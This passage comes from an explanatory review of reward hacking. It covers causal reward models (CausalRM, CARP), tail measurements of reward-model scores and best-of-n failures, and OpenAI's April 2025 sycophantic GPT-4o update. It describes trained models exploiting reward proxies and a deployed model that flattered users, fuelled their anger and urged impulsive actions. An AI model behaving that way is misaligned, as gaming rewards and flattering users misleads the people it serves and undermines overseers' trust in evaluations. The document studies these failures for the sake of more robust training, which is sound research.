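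If δ is 4, applicants with incomes of 1 or more also move to 5, and they repay too. The rule therefore makes no errors when δ is 2 or more. If δ is 1, applicants with incomes between 3 and 4 stay where they are, and the bank wrongly refuses those with the hidden advantage. A rule that also gave credit for education would let applicants put their effort into education, which doesn't help them repay.

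The theorem holds only if the ambiguous region has an upper edge and everyone in the region can get past that edge with limited effort. These conditions exclude hidden problems that no attainable income can offset, such as an illness that would make someone default however much they earned. Góis and colleagues name both conditions as limitations. They also assume that repayment never becomes less likely as income rises, which rules out a turning point.

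The bank's cut-off adds a separate protection by limiting the effort that the causal feature makes useful. An applicant with an income of 5 gains nothing by raising it further, so a larger δ brings more people up to the cut-off but takes nobody past it. The running club could get the same protection by paying a fixed bonus for reaching 8 hours a week instead of paying by the hour. Every member who started below 8 hours and responded would end at exactly 8, with a fitness of 4.8, however large the bonus. Fitness would still peak at 10 hours, but the bonus would give nobody a reason to train beyond 8.

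The cut-off still has to be in the right place. Suppose the club wanted members with a fitness of at least 10 and used the straight line it had fitted to members who trained 0 to 4 hours. The line would put the cut-off at 12.3 hours, but members who trained that much would be past the peak, with a fitness of only 4.7. The theorem guarantees that a suitable rule exists when the outcome never falls, but a bank must know where the ambiguous region ends to use it.

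### Learning a causal rule from past data

Góis and colleagues also consider an institution that has only data from before anyone adapted. Here the outcome is partly random, so no rule can be perfect. They prove that if the institution uses the best classifier based on causal features, its expected loss after people adapt is at most

H(U) + H(Y | X),

where H(U) measures how unpredictable the hidden variable is and H(Y | X) how unpredictable the outcome remains once the features are known. For a classifier that also uses spurious features, no such bound exists, because people can change those features until they predict nothing.

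The bound requires the relation between cause and outcome to stay the same when people change the cause. The running club meets that condition, but it fitted its line only to data from its ordinary range, and members who respond to payments move outside that range. After people change the cause, the best causal classifier for the old data remains the best only if those data determine its predictions at the new values.

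Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, states the case for causal features more strongly. Part of a theorem there, labeled "Causal features suffice", holds that a predictor which gives the true average outcome for each value of the causal features does as well as possible in every environment. A club with that predictor could pay members for predicted fitness, and nobody would gain by training more than 10 hours. But getting that predictor is hard, and knowing that training hours affect fitness isn't enough to work out how fitness changes as hours increase.

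The simulations by Góis and colleagues support their theory but can't test it for turning points, because the simulated outcome score is a linear function of the causal feature. As δ increased, the best classifier gave less and less weight to the spurious feature and finally none. When simulated applicants put in more effort than the designers had planned for, the causal classifier kept working but the other did badly.

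Linear effects are a common assumption in this field. Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, assume them throughout and cite earlier work that does the same. Under this assumption, if the first unit of a feature helps, the thousandth helps exactly as much. But Efthymiou and colleagues point out that a change in a causal feature can be undesirable for other reasons. Diet and cholesterol both affect heart disease, but a doctor may prefer that patients improve their diet because cholesterol-lowering drugs can have significant side effects.

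### CausalRM

A language model converts a question and an answer into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and an ordinary reward model computes its score from the whole list. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) introduces CausalRM, which divides the embedding into two shorter lists. It computes the reward only from the first list, which has 128 numbers and is meant to hold whatever determines people's preferences. The second list has 512 numbers and is meant to hold everything else, such as the answer's length.

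Training combines several objectives to create this division. The 128 numbers must predict which answer people preferred. Both lists together must contain enough information to reconstruct the original embedding, though a penalty limits how much each carries. An extra scorer learns to predict preferences from the 512 numbers, while training adjusts the rest of the model to make that scorer fail.

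None of these objectives tests for causation. If longer answers usually win in the training data, then length predicts preferences, and the last objective tends to push length out of the 512 numbers that are supposed to hold it. Yang and colleagues prove that the true causes can be recovered under certain conditions. But the proof assumes data from several environments that differ only in their spurious features, and the training procedure uses preference pairs without environment labels. They acknowledge that finding true causes from preference data alone is an open problem in general.

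CausalRM nevertheless resisted a spurious feature that Yang and colleagues planted. They added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in a set of training dialogues. In the test data, they added the phrase equally often to both. A standard reward model picked the preferred answer 11.4 percentage points less often when trained on the altered data than when trained on the original data. CausalRM's accuracy fell by only 1.7 points. The penalties on information seem to matter a great deal here, since removing both lowered accuracy by 24.6 points, while removing the extra scorer lowered it by 3.3.

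Yang and colleagues also intervened on a feature that matters, by changing only the final answer in solutions to mathematics problems. When they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, CausalRM's score fell in 86% of cases, compared with 65% for a standard reward model. When they replaced a wrong answer with a correct one, the scores rose in almost the same percentages of cases.

These are good tests of whether a reward model responds to the right things. They don't test the range, because a final answer is either right or wrong and can't be too correct.

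### Training against CausalRM

Yang and colleagues then used each reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter language model by reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they measured the goal by the share of final answers that were correct. The familiar problems came from the two collections used in training, and the unfamiliar ones came from five other collections.

| Reward model used in training | Correct, familiar problems | Correct, other problems |
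|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Standard | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| GoalRM | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| CausalRM | 74.0% | 89.6% |

InfoRM and GoalRM are earlier attempts at more robust reward models. InfoRM limits the information available to the reward but doesn't divide it into two lists. The model trained against InfoRM often stopped writing a final answer in the required format, much like the model that learned to write long legal answers without a verdict. Accuracy and predicted reward kept moving together during training with CausalRM, but accuracy fell noticeably with the other three reward models, by varying amounts.

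A separate language model judged answers in open-ended dialogue. On test questions like those used in training, it preferred answers from the model trained with CausalRM in 54.8% of comparisons, preferred answers from the model trained with the standard reward model in 12.1%, and called the rest ties. Two other judge models also favoured CausalRM.

CausalRM's success is meaningful evidence because the training was strong enough to ruin one of the other proxies. But it consisted of only one pass over the training questions, with answers capped at 1,024 tokens. Yang and colleagues don't report the KL divergence, so we can't compare the optimization pressure with that in Gao and colleagues' experiments or in the runs beyond 100 nats that Wang and colleagues describe. Accuracy hadn't started to fall by the end of training, and we don't know whether it would have after many more passes.

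### CARP

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a reader should be able to guess the question from a good answer. Its method, CARP, trains a decoder to predict the embedding of a question from features of the answer. The decoder learns from 20,000 questions with four answers each, three of them written by different language models. The four answers share a subject but differ in style, so style should largely average out. The decoder's prediction error measures how far an answer strays from its question.

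Lu and colleagues add this error to the reward model's training objective. In theory, the resulting reward equals the ordinary reward minus a constant times the error, so answers that fit their question gain relative to those that don't. They also prove that the decoder's output depends almost entirely on what the question asks for and little on style. For the proof, they treat an answer as the sum of a part that comes from the question and a part that comes from style. They assume that these parts are independent and that the style part is light-tailed.

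The decoder is good at detecting padding and flattery. Lu and colleagues had a language model rewrite 300 preferred answers to be longer or more sycophantic, and the decoder gave the original the lower error in 87.7% of cases. But it did no better than chance, at 48.7%, at telling the answers people preferred from those they rejected. Lu and colleagues see this as evidence that the decoder adds information that human labels lack. The result also means that an answer can fit its question well and still be bad, and they warn that the method may reward answers that are on topic but false.

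Adding the error to training raised a 9-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs, from 83.2% to 86.8%. Most of the improvement came from reasoning and difficult chat questions. Accuracy on safety questions fell from 89.7% to 88.2% and, in a smaller model, from 83.2% to 79.1%.

The safety result points to a risk with causal features in general. Doing what the question asks usually makes an answer better, so it is a plausible cause of quality. But if someone asks for help with something harmful, the right answer may be a refusal, and then following the question more closely makes the answer worse. Lu and colleagues already switch off the extra term in extreme cases for this reason. Because the effect changes sign with the kind of question, the failure could appear even without strong optimization.

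Lu and colleagues tested CARP as a proxy only with best-of-8. Adjusted for length, judges' preference for the selected answers over GPT-4's rose from 48.3% with a standard reward model to 49.9% with CARP, and the average answer became about 3% shorter. Best-of-8 reaches a KL divergence of at most 1.2 nats, far less than in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The main experiments with CARP include no reinforcement learning, so they provide very little evidence about how well it works under strong optimization.

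### Length and useful detail

All three accounts of reward hacking treat response length as spurious. Fokoué groups it with bullet points and a confident tone as surface features that raise the estimated reward without affecting what people really prefer. Yang and colleagues give it as an example of a non-causal factor, and Lu and colleagues count it among the artifacts that don't depend on the question.

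But some answers are too short. Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg. "Eight minutes" is a fair answer, and it gets better with the additions that the time starts when the water boils and that a softer yolk takes six. Advice on altitude and the egg's size and age might help a few readers. Most people would still prefer the first three sentences to an answer of fifteen, even if all fifteen are true and on topic.

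Whether length causes helpfulness depends on which words someone adds. An answer can reach 200 words through useful facts or through repetition, so setting its length isn't a clean intervention. For the same reason, a test can show that a reward model has no length bias without showing how it treats detail.

The tests of CausalRM and CARP have this limitation. Yang and colleagues grouped the preferred solutions to mathematics problems by length and compared the groups' average scores. CausalRM's averages had a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 0.09 and 0.12 for two methods designed specifically to remove length bias. The other reward models in the main comparison tended to give longer solutions lower scores. CausalRM's more consistent scores are an improvement, since a correct solution is correct at any length, but the test didn't measure how much detail makes an explanation most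 helpful.

Lu and colleagues rewrote answers to be longer and then shortened them again, keeping the content the same. The standard reward model's preferences between the two versions split about 25 to 75, while CARP's split 48 to 52. An even split is reasonable when the extra words add nothing. They also found almost no linear correlation between the decoder's error and length, but the correlation would also be zero if the error rose and then fell symmetrically as length increased.

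If a feature helps up to a point, leaving it out of the reward forgoes that improvement. In the earlier example about detail, training with a reward that ignores detail doesn't change it, so the goal stays at its starting value. A reward that counts detail does better at any divergence below 128 nats. The best reward would rise with detail up to 10 and then fall, but building it requires finding the peak.

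This choice doesn't quite arise for real reward models, because they can ignore padding and still reward useful facts. CausalRM and CARP are presumably designed to do this. Spurious features then no longer raise the score, and the results with the planted phrase and the rewritten answers are direct evidence that the methods can achieve this. Optimization can then raise the score by adding relevant facts, which at first really improves the answer. But if the reward model learned from answers with two to six useful facts, neither method determines how it will score an answer with forty.

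The length penalty that backfired in Wang and colleagues' experiments suggests a similar problem in the opposite direction, since the shorter answers may have lost something useful. That comparison doesn't show where the peak is either, because the experiments varied how the whole model was trained, not how much detail a given answer contained.

A more direct experiment would vary the amount of detail. Researchers could write versions of the same answer with two, five, ten, twenty and forty relevant facts, ask people to rate them, and check whether the reward model's scores peak at the same version as the human ratings. They would have to repeat this for different kinds of question, since someone asking about the causes of a war can use far more facts than someone asking how to boil an egg.

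## Measurements of real reward models and a failure in a deployed product

Researchers can also study a reward model by scoring thousands of outputs and examining the highest scores, without varying any feature of an answer. If those scores have a heavy tail, a KL penalty may fail to protect the goal. Most measurements so far suggest that the tails are light on ordinary outputs. Light tails would make that failure less likely, but a proxy with light tails can still have a turning point.

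### How to look for a heavy tail

A *quantile plot* compares sorted scores with the values a chosen distribution would produce. With 1,000 scores, for example, the plot pairs the tenth highest with the value that a normal distribution exceeds 1% of the time. If the scores are normally distributed, the points lie on a straight line. If the top end bends upwards, the highest scores are more extreme than a normal distribution would produce. A plot against an exponential distribution is more useful here, because exponential tails are on the border between light and heavy. An upward bend in that plot suggests a heavy tail, and a downward bend suggests a light one.

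The *Hill estimator* measures how heavy the tail of a score distribution is. It divides each of the k highest scores by the (k+1)th highest and averages the logarithms of these ratios. For a power law in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, the estimate is about 1/3 at every cut-off. For standard normal scores, it falls as the cut-off rises, from about 0.20 for the top 4.5% to 0.08 for the top 0.1%. A single value therefore means little, and researchers look for a range of k over which the estimate settles. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes the trade-off in choosing k. A small k stays within the real tail but leaves few scores to average, so chance has more influence.

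The estimate also depends on where the scores' zero is set. Reward models trained on comparisons have no natural zero, since only the gaps between scores affect their predictions. Adding 5 to every standard normal score lowers the estimate for the top 4.5% from 0.20 to about 0.06 without changing the shape of the tail.

Sampling rarely produces extreme scores, so researchers also run automated searches for text that a reward model scores unusually highly. These searches can find text that sampling would never produce, so to judge whether a policy could exploit it, researchers also need to know how unlikely the base policy is to produce it.

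### Two open reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and a larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. For the main test, a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model wrote 16,000 short outputs, each starting from five random tokens, and Starling scored them. The scores were roughly normal, the exponential plot curved downwards, and the Hill estimate did not converge, all of which suggest a light tail.

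Starling's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to interpret. They had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and one outlier on the exponential plot could indicate a truly heavy tail. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of its range but fluctuated elsewhere. A steady 0.20 would match a power law in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x⁵, but normally distributed scores can also give 0.20 at some cut-offs. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the chat model's outputs because they come from a more realistic base policy than random text.

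They then searched for high-scoring sequences. The best one scored about 2.24, while the chat model's outputs averaged about −0.33. Suppose a policy used this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like the chat model. The logarithm of the chat model's probability of producing the sequence is about −1,339.7, so the KL divergence is

0.01 · (1,339.7 + ln 0.01) ≈ 13.35 nats.

The average score would rise by only 0.01 · 2.57, or about 0.026. (The paper prints the average as +0.33, but its result of 0.026 requires −0.33.)

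A policy could use the same 13.35 nats far more effectively by always giving an answer from the top 1 in 630,000 of the chat model's outputs. If the scores were normally distributed even in the far tail, the best possible policy would raise the average score by 5.2 standard deviations. The sequence, used 1% of the time, would have to score more than 500 standard deviations above the average to match that.

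However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and Kwa and colleagues say they can't rule out a tail heavy enough to cause trouble. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) points out that Kwa's team also didn't fit a tail distribution with an explicit shape parameter, or check whether such a fit stays stable as the cut-off changes. The shape parameter, ξ, is positive for a power law and zero for a normal or exponential tail. Its estimate has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√m, where m is the number of scores above the cut-off.

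Even a careful fit would have left much uncertainty. The top 1% of 16,000 outputs is only 160 scores, so if ξ is zero, estimates will typically miss it by up to 0.15 in either direction. A power law in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x¹⁰ is heavy-tailed, but its ξ is 0.1, so 160 scores would not reliably distinguish it from a normal distribution. A log-normal distribution is also heavy-tailed and its ξ is exactly zero, so even finding that ξ is zero would not rule out a heavy tail.

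### Newer reward models

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 mostly agree with those of Kwa and colleagues. *BEACON* (2025) reports that scores from a Nemotron reward model were roughly normally distributed for both correct and incorrect answers, with a different mean and spread for each. It also warns that pooling answers to many questions can hide differences between questions.

*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examines the scores that the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B gave to text a small Llama model wrote for competition mathematics problems. The full distributions were lopsided, often with several peaks, but in an additional check of nine cases, the top 20% of scores closely followed a normal curve in every case. However, the top 20% of a normal distribution begins only 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, so most of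 those scores are good but not extreme.

Zhang and colleagues used the same Skywork model in their adversarial search for meaningless text with high scores. They found abnormally high scores, and under a KL penalty the upper tail became heavier than normal. This doesn't quite contradict the other measurement, because they measured the tail under a policy trained to find such text, whereas the theorems on KL limits depend on how often the base policy produces it. The search does show that testing a reward model on ordinary outputs can miss high scores that training can reach.

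No reward model's scores can be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, so what matters in practice is whether some outputs score high enough, given how unlikely they are, to justify the divergence needed for a policy to produce them more often. The best sequence the search found for Starling scores far too low, and the scores of the sequences it missed are unknown.

### Light tails and bad top scores

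All these studies measured the reward, but the theorems used to predict what happens to the goal are about the error. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed reward strongly suggests a light-tailed error. If the error were heavy-tailed and the reward were not, the goal would also need a heavy tail, and the two would have to cancel almost exactly, which would be unusual.

That still doesn't make the proxy safe. In the earlier example about detail in answers, the proxy is exactly normally distributed under the base policy, so a quantile plot of its scores would be a straight line. But the goal peaks at 32 nats and then falls. A tail measurement uses only the proxy's scores, so it can't detect changes in the relation between proxy and goal.

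Kwa and colleagues found light tails in open reward models. Independent light-tailed errors don't cause overoptimization, yet Gao and colleagues had seen gold rewards fall. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that error and goal are dependent, because outputs with large errors tend to have features that people dislike. They also suggest that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that the models Gao and colleagues trained at OpenAI might have heavier-tailed errors than open ones.

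Later measurements support the idea of dependence. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. They used six recent reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more.

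Suppose that correct and wrong answers are equally common and both have normal scores. Correct answers average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Among answers that score 3, correct ones are 3.6 times as common as wrong ones. Among answers that score 6, wrong ones are 5.6 times as common as correct ones. Yano and colleagues estimate the number of draws at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one as

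exp( (difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²) ),

which is about 90 here. They describe this as a rough scale and not the exact turning point. As n grows further, the share of correct selections tends to zero, although both distributions have light tails.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) checked more directly whether high-scoring answers are good. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question, and compared the highest-scoring eighth of answers with the average answer. The top eighth was correct less often than average in only 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, and all six involved writing programs.

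The reward models failed in two ways. With Eurus-RM-7B, best-of-2 did better than choosing at random, but by n = 32 the share of correct programs had fallen 5.9 percentage points below its peak. Three others lowered the share of correct programs from the second draw onwards. At n = 32, a Starling 7B model had lowered it by 16.5 points and a Nemotron model with 340 billion parameters by 7.6 points. These three ranked even ordinary programs badly, so strong optimization isn't needed to explain their failure. Gui and colleagues did not establish which features of the wrong programs led to the high scores.

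They also tested whether they could predict the failures. They computed several measures on one half of the data, then checked on the other half where a limit on n would have helped. The spread of the highest scores, which can be computed without knowing which answers are correct, did not predict this. It had a 0.36 chance of ranking a randomly chosen case where a limit helped above one where it didn't, and guessing would give 0.5. The chance was 0.98 for a measure of how often the top-scoring answers were correct, and 0.97 for the reward model's overall accuracy at ranking answers. Only 9 of the 130 cases benefited from a limit, so these figures are imprecise, but the advantage of knowing which answers are correct is large.

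Checking the answers also has a limit, because Gui and colleagues prove that no finite set of answers can rule out a later fall in the goal. If one output in a million is worthless but gets a top score, best-of-32 selects such an output about once in 31,000 attempts, while best-of-a-million selects one about 63% of the time. A test with 32 answers per question covers at most 2.5 nats of KL divergence, and reinforcement learning can go much further.

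### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published two accounts of a failure in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. By Sunday 27 April, it had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

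The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, changed how memory was used, and included newer data. OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, which probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though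 OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Offline tests before the release covered areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests OpenAI required for a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model in an A/B test, where different users get different versions, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

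The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the developers had just trained the model on a reward based on such ratings. A model that had learned to win approval without helping users would have done well on both the reward and the test.

Heavy tails probably don't explain this failure. A rating has only two possible values, and users met the flattery in everyday conversations, not in rare and bizarre outputs. But OpenAI hasn't published how it converted ratings into rewards, so outsiders can't check this.

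### Too much agreement or the wrong kind

One explanation is extremal. On this account, some agreeableness helps people, but training pushed it past the point where more of it makes replies worse. A beginner who shares a first computer program may learn more from a reply that starts with what works than from a bare list of faults, but learns nothing from a reply that calls a broken program brilliant. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, lends this explanation some support. It says that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects, and that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

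This could also explain why each change looked good separately. Suppose helpfulness follows the running club's formula, V = u − u²/20, where u is agreeableness. The old model has a u of 2, and each of three changes adds 6. Any one of them raises V from 1.8 to 4.8, but all three together raise u to 20 and reduce V to 0.

The other explanation is causal Goodhart. Even small amounts of agreement may win approval without helping. If someone wrongly believes that two medicines are safe to take together, even a mildly agreeable answer is worse than a correction. This explanation also fits the good results for the separate changes, because without a test for sycophancy, each change could have done a little harm that nobody measured.

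Both explanations are probably right about different parts of the behaviour. Warmth and encouragement plausibly help up to a point, but fuelling someone's anger or urging them to act on impulse is much less likely to help, even in moderation. The reward signal also matters. Sycophancy did not clearly increase in the training runs by Wang and colleagues, so training on preferences does not automatically produce it, and OpenAI's suspicion of the thumbs ratings is reasonable.

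An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would write several versions of the same answer, from blunt to gushing, with the same facts and advice, and randomly assign users to them. They would record users' ratings and separately measure whether the answer helped, for example by whether users corrected a mistake or were still glad of a decision months later. If helpfulness rises and then falls as the answers become more gushing, while ratings keep rising, the failure is extremal. If ratings rise but helpfulness never does, the failure is causal. Researchers would need to test users who are right separately from users who are wrong, because an average over both groups could show a peak that neither group has.

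OpenAI could also train versions of the model that differ only in the weight on thumbs ratings, and measure how much each version helps users. If help peaked at a moderate weight, that would show that the ratings are useful up to a point, but not whether agreeableness is. The company's two accounts don't report the weight it used or any measurements of sycophancy before and after the update.
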